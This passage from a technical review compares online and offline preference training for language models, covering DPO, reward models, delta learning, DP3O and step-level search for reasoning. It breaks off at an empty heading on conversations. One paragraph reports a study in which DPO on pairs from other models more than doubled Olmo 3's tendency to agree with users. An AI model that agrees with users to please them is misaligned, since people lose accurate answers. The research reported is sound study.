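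When the offline responses also came from the starting model, offline DPO no longer did worse, even though the other version still used a separate reward model. This suggests that the source of the responses caused much of the original difference. The change to GPT-4o's labels could also have helped close the gap, particularly since GPT-4o judged the results.

Reward models generalised better than policies. Swamy and colleagues used the same data to train a separate reward model, DPO's implicit reward, and a version of the implicit reward without the reference model. The separate model predicted unseen comparisons best, followed by the version without a reference and then ordinary DPO. The order was the same when they were used to pick the best of many newly written summaries. This agrees with the earlier evidence that implicit rewards are fragile on new kinds of text, but that fragility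 doesn't explain why the separate model was also better on familiar data.

### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues propose that many tasks have a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that a simple rule can identify a good response but the policy needed to write one is much more complicated. Reward-model training tends to find simple rules first, and reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that does well by such a rule, so the two stages need to search only the policies that suit simple rules. Offline DPO searches among all policies, so it can go wrong in more ways when the number of comparisons is limited.

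This seems to contradict the equivalence theorem, since every reward function corresponds to a policy, but it is much easier to compute the reward from the policy than the policy from the reward. A policy's implicit reward follows directly from its token probabilities. Finding the policy for a given reward requires working out, for each possible next token, how good the complete responses that could follow it are. DPO has to learn those token-level judgements from the comparisons, whereas a separate reward model only has to score finished text.

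Suppose a reader only cares whether a summary mentions a product's price. A reward model can check the finished text for a price, but a policy has to estimate at every word whether the sentence still leaves room for one and how likely the policy is to include one later.

Several results fit the proposal. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose summaries almost as well as those the same size as the policy, and larger ones brought no visible benefit. This suggests that judging a summary takes relatively little capacity. If the proposal is right, online training should also lose its advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

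The first test made writing simpler by asking for two-word summaries. This cut the limit from 53 tokens to 5 and left little need to plan ahead. A round of online training then improved the offline policy by at most about one percentage point. The second test made judging harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the sequence of words matches a human-written summary. A perfect judge would need to know that summary, and a writer who knew it could copy it. Online training did not improve the score. More offline training raised it slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

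Online training therefore lost its advantage where the proposal predicted, but there are other explanations for both results. Short responses also give the policy less room to diverge from the data. If training makes each token 1 per cent more probable, a 53-token summary becomes about 70 per cent more probable, but a 5-token one only 5 per cent. On ROUGE-L, the reward model had to predict the wording of a summary it was not given. If its predictions were poor, its labels would have been of little use, however hard judging was relative to writing. A more direct test would keep the response length and the labeller's accuracy constant while varying how hard it is to write a good response.

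### When the models cannot represent the answer

The equivalence theorem also assumes that the models can represent the right answer. Shi and colleagues study what happens when they cannot. They assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, so the models' limitations are the only source of error. They measure success by the RLHF objective, calculated with the true reward.

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the optimum | Result |
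|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and online sampling may not help DPO catch up |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum, and RLHF may not |
| No | No, and the two classes are equivalent | RLHF and offline DPO do equally well, and online DPO can beat both |

An example from the paper explains the second row. Two responses have a reward of 1 and a third has a reward of 0. The policy starts with equal probabilities and must keep the log-probability of the bad response halfway between those of the two good ones. Because the two good responses are equally good, DPO keeps their probabilities equal, which forces it to give the bad response the same probability too. RLHF does not have to reproduce the comparisons, so with a small $\beta$ it can concentrate on one good response and almost never write the bad one. Online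 DPO still tries to match the comparisons, so fresh responses do not solve the problem.

If the reward model has this limitation and the policy does not, the outcome reverses. The reward model must give all three responses the same score, so reinforcement learning gets no signal to change the starting policy. DPO can learn the true difference directly.

The last row uses an example with three responses, X, Y and Z, whose single feature equals 0, 1 and 3 respectively. Their true rewards are 0, 4 and 0, but both the reward model and the policy's implicit reward must be linear in the feature. The starting model writes X and Y 49.5 per cent of the time each, and Z 1 per cent. The results below assume $\beta = 1$ and enough correctly labelled comparisons.

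| | X | Y | Z | Average reward | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Offline DPO, or RLHF with the same limitation | 3% | 30% | 67% | 1.2 | −1.4 |
| Online DPO | 32% | 63% | 5% | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Nearly all informative pairs from the starting model compare X with Y. The best line through them rises steeply and gives Z a very high score, so offline training moves the policy to Z, which is no better than X. Online training starts in the same direction, but as Z becomes more common, more comparisons show it losing to Y, and the line becomes less steep. Online DPO still cannot represent the true rewards, but its errors matter less because they fall on responses that the current policy seldom writes.

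This advantage does not explain the original puzzle, because the analysis gives online DPO new, correct labels. A reward model fitted to the old comparisons would still have scored Z higher when labelling the fresh pairs. The case is closer to training where people or an answer checker provide the labels.

Shi and colleagues also found a difference with limited data, even when both models could represent the answer. In their example, a response has two tokens and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. A reward model that exploits this needs to learn about only those $k$ features. A policy also has to account for what is likely to follow the first token, which can involve all $d$ of them. The errors, measured as average squared differences in reward over $n$ comparisons, then scale as

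$$\text{reward model: } \frac{k \log d}{n}, \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n}$$

With 5 relevant features out of 1,000, the lower limit on DPO's error is about 29 times the reward model's error, ignoring constants. In this case, judging is easier to learn than writing. But the reward model reaches the smaller error only with a method that searches for the best set of $k$ features, which quickly becomes impractical. A faster method has a weaker guarantee, of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The lower limit on DPO's error applies only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, and for $n$ that large, the faster method's guarantee is no better than DPO's.

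Experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) followed the expected pattern. RLHF beat online DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen and the reward model was exact. With a restricted reward model and a fully trainable policy, online DPO did better. RLHF also did worse when both were restricted, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the reward model being weaker than the policy. None of these experiments tested equivalent policy and reward model classes. In a separate comparison on 1,000 to 9,000 labelled pairs, the reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

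### Whether the explanations compete

Coverage alone cannot explain the result of the shuffling experiment. The shuffled pairs contained everything the online policy had written, so they had the same coverage as in the original run, but they trained a worse policy. This does not necessarily refute the coverage account, because its theorems describe policies that minimise their loss exactly and belong to a class containing the optimum, whereas Tang and colleagues' policies could not even rank their own responses. The difference between shuffled and original data narrowed on two of three tasks when the policies were larger, as we would expect if limited capacity was part of the problem.

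The example with X, Y and Z shows how the order of training data could matter when a policy has limited capacity. Suppose we train the policy on a fixed dataset with half its pairs from the starting model and half from the final online policy. The dataset contains all the responses, correctly labelled, but the policy that fits it best writes Z 15 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for online DPO, because it has to compromise between the two halves. The last updates in an online run depend only on what the policy writes at that point, whereas shuffled data include comparisons from every stage until the end of training. A policy flexible enough to fit all the comparisons would not have to compromise.

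Other results in Tang and colleagues' study support the coverage explanation. Training on data from the finished online policy failed even though the responses were good, and data that included the starting model's own responses did better. The comparisons evidently have to cover both what the model writes at the start of training and what it should write later, and an online run covers these in turn.

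The difference between judging and writing explains how the policy can still learn something new from the labels in the old comparisons. The separate preference model learned more from those labels than the policies did, and online training uses its judgements to train the policy. But this cannot explain the effect of shuffling, because the shuffled and original runs used identical labels. Using on-policy responses also does not by itself explain why online training stopped helping on ROUGE-L.

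The accounts are therefore better combined than treated as alternatives. A separate labeller can judge responses better than the policy has learned to from the same data, and fresh responses apply those judgements to text that the policy currently writes. How much each contributes probably depends on the task and the size of the policy. Replaying the data from one online run in several orders, with labellers of different accuracy, would measure the two contributions separately. Repeating this with larger policies would show how much of the effect of order comes from limited capacity.

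## When responses from elsewhere work as well or better

Tang and colleagues found that excellent responses from a finished policy did little to improve the model they started from. In other experiments, though, pairs written entirely by other models improved a model more than its own responses did, mostly when the model started out weak.

### Two rounds in four orders

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, gave three models two rounds of DPO and tried every order of off-policy and on-policy pairs. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback. For the on-policy pairs, the model wrote two responses to each UltraFeedback prompt at the start of the round. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds of pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

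| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3 had already been through RLHF, and in the first round it gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback. Zephyr had only been through supervised fine-tuning, and it gained less than half as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback. But after a round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's own responses added 12.5 points. Training on the two kinds of pair in the opposite order left it 11 points lower. Phi-2, the smallest model, hardly changed under any order, and with 805 questions,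 some of its differences could be due to chance.

Part of what Zephyr learned from UltraFeedback was to write more. Its average answer grew from 824 characters to 1,903 after one off-policy round, but only to 1,278 after one on-policy round. Asked to fill the gap in "She was wearing a ____ dress", the starting model answered "Red". After training on UltraFeedback and then on its own responses, it offered ten alternatives with explanations. A model that mostly writes short answers gives the labeller few long ones to choose, so it may be slow to find this style by itself. (The benchmark corrects for length, but a fuller answer can still win on its content.)

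### Two stages, and a test to tell them apart

Sun and colleagues propose that training has two stages. In the first, *preference injection*, the model has learned little about the labeller's preferences and benefits most from varied responses. In the second, *preference fine-tuning*, it already writes fairly good responses and benefits most from high-quality ones.

To separate these properties from the question of who wrote the responses, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3. These pairs were off-policy for Zephyr, but they were of higher quality than UltraFeedback's and less varied, meaning that the model gave the two responses in a pair more similar probabilities. In the first round, Llama-3's pairs added 5.4 points, about the same as Zephyr's own pairs and far less than UltraFeedback's 12.7. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round on Llama-3's pairs added 8.6 points,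 while a second round on UltraFeedback added 3.0.

This fits the two stages, but quality doesn't explain why Zephyr's own pairs did best in the second round. At that point Llama-3 scored 24.6 on the benchmark and Zephyr only 20.8, yet Zephyr's own pairs added 4 points more than Llama-3's pairs. On-policy data therefore seems to have an advantage apart from quality.

The test for which stage a model has reached starts from an imaginary writer $\pi_G$, whose probabilities reproduce the labeller's preferences:

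$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y \mid x) - \log \pi_G(y' \mid x)\big)$$

The better training data should come from whichever source is closer to this writer. Nobody can calculate that distance, so Sun and colleagues ask how often each source would rank two responses in the same order as the labeller. They assume that each source gives its own responses the higher probability, which held in 84 to 97 per cent of comparisons for the models they trained. The test then comes down to counting wins. For each prompt, the labeller compares two responses by the model with two from the outside dataset. If the model's own responses win more than half the comparisons, it should train on them. (The paper's formula for the score has the two sides the wrong way round, judging by its algorithm and results.)

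| Starting point | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| After an off-policy round | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| After an on-policy round | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

The rule picked the better data in eight of these nine cases. The exception was Zephyr after an on-policy round, which gained more from UltraFeedback despite a score of 0.58. The rule was also right in all six cases with two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. With SLiC-HF, a different preference loss, it was again right in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, it favoured on-policy pairs for Llama-3 after an off-policy round, but training on them cut the win rate from 28.9 to 12.7.

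Developers can use the score to predict which data will work better, because calculating it before training takes about 3 per cent of the computation needed for one pass through the data. The stages only describe the results, because a model is assigned to a stage according to which data worked better for it. The score's 14 correct predictions out of 15 are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same kind of data worked better every time in four of the five models. Predicting those results mostly required separating strong models from weak ones. The better kind of data changed only for Zephyr, where the score was right two times out of three.

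Even that switch has another explanation. Zephyr's second off-policy round seems to have used the same UltraFeedback pairs as its first, and a model learns less from repeated pairs. When Zephyr first trained on those pairs after an on-policy round, they added 8.5 points instead of 3.0. The rule would also almost certainly have selected Llama's pairs over Zephyr's own in the first round, although Llama's pairs were no better. The comparison is an easy way to check whether a model is far behind the outside data, but I would not rely on it to decide when to switch.

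### How much the chosen response matters

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, attribute most of DPO's gains to the quality of the chosen responses. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

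Training favours responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. If a response is very rare among the chosen, the ratio of its frequency there to its frequency among the rejected is small whether the response makes up 5 or 20 per cent of the rejected. Pan and colleagues therefore expected the exact choice of rejected responses to matter less.

They tested this on the fine-tuned starting model of Tülu 3, which scored 12.7 per cent on AlpacaEval 2. A reward model ranked five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. The trained model scored between 33.6 and 36.5 when the best response was chosen, whichever of the other four was rejected. When the worst response was rejected, the score rose from 25.8 to 36.5 as the chosen response improved from second-worst to best.

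Improving the chosen response also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected response, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical added only 0.8 to 1.4.

They then mixed in rejected responses written by the model being trained.

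| Chosen responses | No on-policy data | 10% on-policy | 20% on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher quality | 34.5 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| Lower quality | 25.8 | 27.7 | 27.4 |

With good chosen responses, adding a small share of on-policy data raised the score by nearly 5 points, and doubling that share added nothing more. Accuracy on school mathematics rose by about a point, while the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by about two. Pan and colleagues stopped at 20 per cent because earlier work, including the Tülu 3 paper, had linked heavy use of on-policy data to unstable training.

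### A fixed good response against a fresh one

When every chosen response comes from a fixed outside source and the current model writes every rejected one, half of the training text is on-policy. Pan and colleagues show that this training is still close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

When $\beta$ is small and the model is still near the reference, the weighting factor in the DPO gradient is about one half for every pair. This leaves

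$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y_w \sim \pi_w}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y_l \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]\Big)$$

The second average is zero, as it always is over the model's own responses. The first average is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning. A more exact calculation adds a weak KL penalty:

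$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{y_w \sim \pi_w}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

In their experiment, this kind of online DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for plain fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. On four other tests, the two differed by less than a point.

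Swamy and colleagues proved a related result about self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a 2024 method that treats responses from a fine-tuning dataset as chosen and the model's own as rejected. If the logistic loss is replaced by a linear one, the weighting factor is the same for every pair throughout training, the rejected responses drop out, and SPIN equals supervised fine-tuning in expectation. With the logistic loss, the equivalence weakens as training proceeds. Once a pair's margin reaches 3, its factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, so DPO nearly stops training on it, whereas supervised fine-tuning would continue.

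The result explains why fresh responses on one side of a pair bring only some of the benefits of online training. The model's own response always loses, so the labels contain no information about which of its own responses is better. The model mostly gains what it could gain by imitating the outside source.

### Stronger models from weaker responses

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) improved a model by training it on pairs of responses that both came from models no better than itself. Imitation cannot explain this improvement. They argue that a model can learn from the difference in quality within a pair, which they call the delta, even when neither response is worth copying.

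Their simplest experiment counted section headings in bold type. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per response. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that favoured three headings over two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Pairs that favoured two over three lowered it to 1.1, and pairs in which both responses had three headings left it at 6.1.

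Pan and colleagues' formula explains this, although they instead conclude from it that we should not expect a model to write much better responses than the chosen ones. Suppose a strong model writes good, fair and poor responses in the proportions below, a weak model supplies the chosen responses, and a still weaker model supplies the rejected ones.

| | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
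| Weak model (chosen responses) | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Weaker model (rejected responses) | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Strong model after DPO, $\beta = 1$ | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Strong model after DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 81% | 18% | 1% |

Few of the chosen responses are good, but good responses are twice as common among them as among the rejected ones, so DPO makes good responses more likely. Copying the weak model would have reduced their share to 20 per cent. A smaller $\beta$ moves the model further in the same direction, which helps if the direction is right but can also lead to excesses such as 81 headings in a response.

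For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues used the same starting model as Pan and colleagues and the prompts from Tülu 3's preference data. They used Qwen 2.5 3B to generate every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to generate every rejected one, with no judge. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B before DPO | 57.2 |
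| After DPO on Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| After DPO on Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| After DPO on Tülu 3's own preference data | 63.0 |

The average obscures a large gap on the MATH benchmark, where Qwen 3B scored 63.1 and the Tülu model only 31.2, so the chosen responses came from a model that was much stronger at maths. But training also improved the Tülu model where Qwen 3B was weaker. On a test of following precise instructions, the Tülu model's score rose from 71.3 to 78.6, while Qwen 3B scored 64.0.

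Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Performance rose with the difference in quality up to about half a point on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses stopped helping much once they matched the level of the model being trained. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues, who found that performance kept rising as the chosen responses improved, but their weaker chosen responses may have been below that level. The two studies measured quality on different scales, so their results don't show whether this explains the difference.

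Two pairings made the model worse. In both, the preferred response came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The probabilities of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both responses are much better than what the model writes, lowering the probability of the rejected one suppresses good behaviour. Tang and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained on pairs from a finished policy.

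They also proved a version of the result for a simple classifier, in which each model is a direction in space and its accuracy depends on the angle to the correct direction. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of these angles for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training can improve the student if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0 \times (\text{overlap between the student's errors and the difference in the teachers' errors})$$

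With cosines of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the student is wrong about 20 per cent of the time and the teachers 33 and 40 per cent. The left side is 0.072, so the student improves as long as the overlap is below 0.09. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, errors in unrelated directions typically have an overlap of about 0.008. The errors of language models trained on similar text probably overlap more, so the proof shows how weak teachers can help, but not that they usually will.

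Delta learning shows that DPO can produce large gains without on-policy data. But Geng and colleagues did not compare their pairs with fresh responses from the model itself, so online training might have produced larger gains.

### What open developers do

Few developers document their preference data in full, but Tülu 3's did. They collected responses to 271,000 prompts from a pool of models that included the one they were tuning, had GPT-4o score them, and paired the highest-scoring response with a lower one. Geng and colleagues' weak pairs included no responses from the model being tuned and worked equally well. But they also changed the other models and the labels, so the result doesn't show how much the on-policy responses contributed. On OLMo 2 7B, whose original preference data was built in nearly the same way as Tülu 3's, the weak pairs again matched the original data, scoring 55.0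 against 54.8.

The developers of Olmo 3 then adopted delta learning, pairing responses that had stopped being useful by themselves with much worse ones to train the model's reasoning (*Olmo 3*, 2025). *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the DPO data it studied for the 7-billion-parameter model. About 125,000 pairs used delta learning, GPT-4.1 picked the winners and losers for another 125,000 from the responses of 23 open models, and 10,000 covered longer conversations.

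In both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, DPO is followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model learns from its own responses. DPO on response pairs from elsewhere can therefore prepare a model for on-policy training and doesn't have to replace that training.

Preference pairs built from other models' responses can teach behaviour that their designers did not intend. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data* found that Olmo 3's tendency to agree with users more than doubled after DPO, and that reinforcement learning did not remove it. The rate was higher after training on the delta pairs alone than on the GPT-judged pairs alone. If a larger model differs from a smaller one in how readily it agrees with users, training on pairs that prefer the larger model's responses also teaches that difference.

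*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) casts doubt on relying on a single pair of models. Training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on responses from five such pairs in turn produced an average gain of 0.55 points over seven benchmarks, compared with 3.18 from the mixed preference data of OLMo 2 1B. Pairing Qwen3 32B with Qwen3 0.6B, as the Olmo 3 developers did, added only 0.17. The result may not carry over to Olmo 3, because the trained models were small and had already been through post-training. Still, it suggests that a variety of sources matters as well as a difference in quality between the paired responses.

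### A better use of the old pairs

Offline training may be able to match the gains of iterative training without fresh responses. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) starts from the finding that a separate preference model learns more from the same comparisons than a policy does. Its method, DP3O, passes the preference model's knowledge to the policy without generating any new responses.

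DP3O first trains a preference model on the dataset, then has it estimate the probability $\hat p$ that the chosen response in each pair really is better. It mixes this estimate with the original label to get a target,

$$q = \alpha + (1 - \alpha)\,\hat p$$

and trains the policy until its own preference probability matches the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DP3O}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[q \log \sigma(\Delta) + (1 - q)\log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

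Here $\Delta$ is the DPO margin between the chosen and rejected responses. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, which keeps pushing the margin of a pair with a single label wider, however close the two responses were. If $\hat p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the target is 0.8, and training stops widening the pair's margin at about 1.4.

The extra information reduces the noise in the labels but adds the preference model's errors. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that this trade-off is worthwhile. When they flipped labels at random, a policy's implicit reward could memorise all the wrong labels, but a separate preference model of the same size could not, so it is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

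The comparison used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's dialogue data, with a larger reward model as the judge. The average combines win rates against the starting model and against the dataset's chosen responses.

| Method | Against the starting model | Against the chosen responses | Average | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 82.7% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
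| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 84.3% | 61.1% | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

DP3O took 42 per cent less time than iterative DPO and closed about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. It closed 71 per cent of the gap when measured against the starting model, but only 40 per cent against the chosen responses and 35 per cent in average reward. Zhang and colleagues call its performance comparable to that of iterative DPO, which is generous, especially as iterative DPO had gained 11 points in its last round and might have improved further. The rest of the gap is a rough estimate of how much fresh responses add once the policy has a good source of labels.

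The order changed when labels were unreliable. With 30 per cent of the preferences reversed, DP3O averaged 59.6 per cent, iterative DPO 54.4 and offline DPO 49.1. With 45 per cent reversed, iterative DPO fell to 11.3, below offline DPO's 37.6, because it kept generating responses and labelling them with a bad preference model. On larger models, the gains over offline DPO were smaller, at 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral-7B and 1.1 for Llama-3-8B.

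### When outside responses help

The case for outside responses is strongest when a model is so weak at a task that none of its own samples are worth preferring. Online DPO usually has to skip problems that the model almost never solves, whereas a correct solution from elsewhere can be paired with almost any of the model's own attempts as the rejected response. Training on such pairs is close to imitation, which is useful here because it can lead the model to produce solutions it almost never produced before. Zephyr's results suggest moving to the model's own responses once they can compete with the outside ones.

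Outside responses can also help a capable model if they are much better than its own and are used as the chosen responses. If the rejected response is excellent too, a weaker model may learn to avoid both. A developer with only excellent outside responses would probably do better to pair each one with a rejected response closer to what the model writes, or simply to fine-tune on the outside responses.

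When neither condition holds, the choice can depend on how much computation and labelling each approach needs. One stored dataset can train many models, whereas on-policy pairs have to be generated and labelled again for each. Delta pairs take particularly little work, because small models generate them and nobody has to judge them. Geng and colleagues estimate that generating the chosen responses with a 3-billion-parameter model took about 6 per cent of the computation that Tülu 3's data required. A developer can also combine the two approaches by adding a small share of on-policy responses to a stored dataset. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, using on-policy responses in 10 per cent of the roughly 42,000 UltraFeedback pairs, or about 4,200, was enough for most of the benefit they measured.

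## Recovering from earlier mistakes in long reasoning, conversations and agent tasks

Most of the experiments so far scored a single response to a single prompt. In long reasoning, a conversation or a task with tools, an early mistake also changes what the model has to deal with next. The classic argument for training a model in the states it reaches itself is based on this effect. It comes from imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's actions.

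### How errors compound

Suppose a learner copies an expert driver and, in the states the expert visits, picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$. Once it has drifted towards the edge of the road, it is in states that the expert never visited, where it may go wrong far more often. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give limits on the extra cost over $T$ steps when each step costs at most 1:

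$$\text{trained on the expert's states: } T^2\varepsilon, \qquad \text{trained on the learner's own states: } u\,T\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average error rate in the states used for training, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant. If the expert cannot recover, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the two limits are then the same.

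With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $T = 100$ and $u = 1$, the limits are 10 and 0.1. The quadratic growth does occur in some problems. In an example that Ross and colleagues take from Kääriäinen, a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before, with an error rate of 0.001 when it is given the correct previous item. Supervised fine-tuning also trains a language model to predict from correct previous items. When the model continues from its own output instead, the formula for the example gives an average of 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000.

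Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), first trains the learner on the expert's demonstrations. The learner then acts by itself, and the expert records what they would have done in each state it visited. DAgger adds these records to the dataset, retrains the learner on all the data and repeats. In early rounds the expert can take control part of the time, so that a poor learner does not fill the dataset with states that a better one would never reach. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the trained policies meets the second limit to within a constant.

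Like DAgger, online DPO trains on states the model itself reaches, but it gets much less information about them. DAgger's expert gives the right action in every state, whereas DPO's labeller only chooses between two finished responses.

### Whether a language model can recover

Swamy and colleagues doubt that the argument applies to language models. A model can only add tokens to its response, so a false price in a summary stays there whatever the model writes next. They argue that a model cannot learn to recover from its mistakes unless it has some way to backtrack.

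The case for training on the model's own states depends on recovery, especially when a labeller gives the whole response one score between 0 and 1. Suppose the expert always makes the same choice in the same state. A learner trained on the expert's states then leaves the expert's path with probability at most $T\varepsilon$, or 0.1 in the example, and loses at most one point when it does. Its expected loss is therefore at most 0.1 rather than 10. Training on its own states lowers this limit only if some mistakes can be repaired. If the expert could rescue nine responses in ten from any state, $u$ would be 0.1 and the limit would fall to 0.01.

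A model can recover from a mistake without deleting it. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so a later line can correct an earlier one, and the mistake doesn't count against the response if the labeller checks only the answer. The model can also correct itself after the user's next message in a conversation, or after a tool returns an error. The short summaries that Swamy and colleagues studied leave little room for such corrections.

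A model can practise noticing and repairing mistakes only in contexts that already contain them. Responses from a stronger model contain few of the mistakes that a weaker model makes, so they show few of the corrections the weaker model needs. In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) suggest that this kind of mismatch between the training data and a model's own behaviour explains why other researchers had found that language models failed to ask users for missing information and failed to correct their own errors in mathematics.

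### Which step went wrong

Even when the model writes both responses, a DPO label does not show where the worse one went wrong. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, the model gets each one right with probability 0.95, and a single wrong step spoils the answer, so the model solves 36 per cent of problems. An incorrect solution contains on average 1.6 wrong steps and 18.4 right ones, but DPO lowers the probability of all 20, except where the chosen solution has the same steps after the same prefix. Over many pairs, the decreases for right steps are largely offset by increases when the same steps appear in chosen solutions, but the model needs many samples to learn which steps were wrong.

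*Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) compares single steps instead. The search builds a tree of partial solutions, where each branch is a next step sampled from the current model. It favours branches that look promising or have rarely been tried, and continues them to an answer. It then passes the results back up the tree to estimate the value of every step. These values combine the correctness of the final answer with the model's confidence that the reasoning so far is right.

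At each depth, the best and worst of the alternative next steps form a DPO pair. Both follow the same prefix, which the model wrote itself, so the label applies to one decision in a state that the model has actually reached. The loss also allows for wrong labels, by treating the label as wrong with probability

$$\alpha = \frac{N_l}{N_w + N_l}$$

where $N_w$ and $N_l$ count the search's visits to the chosen and rejected steps. If it visited the chosen step nine times and the rejected one three times, $\alpha$ is 0.25.

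Xie and colleagues trained Mistral-7B in rounds, sampling from the latest model each time. For comparison, they ran an offline version that kept sampling from the starting model, and an online version that used a similar amount of sampling and compared whole responses. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two mathematics benchmarks and two tests of science and common sense.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
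|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 75.9 | 28.9 | 60.6 | 54.1 |
| Single steps, offline | 79.9 | 31.9 | 70.8 | 68.5 |
| Whole responses, online | 79.7 | 32.9 | 75.3 | 63.1 |
| Single steps, online | 80.7 | 32.2 | 76.4 | 74.8 |

On mathematics, the three kinds of preference training scored within about a point of each other. Comparing single steps helped a lot on CommonsenseQA but only slightly on ARC-Challenge. The online gains on these two tests may also be partly due to the amount of data, since the online versions used nearly half the training data and the offline version used 19 per cent.

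Label accuracy seems to have mattered more on mathematics. When Xie and colleagues added steps from reference solutions to the search, the share of correct training signals rose from 81.2 to 97.9 per cent, and the scores rose to 81.8 on GSM8K and 34.7 on MATH. The model did not write these added steps, so the best result on mathematics came from a mixture of its own reasoning steps and someone else's. Unless the prompt included an example answer, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right from wrong reasoning on MATH.

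The method may also teach the model to avoid mistakes more than to recover from them. The search mostly visits promising prefixes, and it favours the most visited ones when choosing where to form pairs. Few pairs are therefore likely to begin just after a serious error, where the model would have to practise recovering.

### Conversations that another model began

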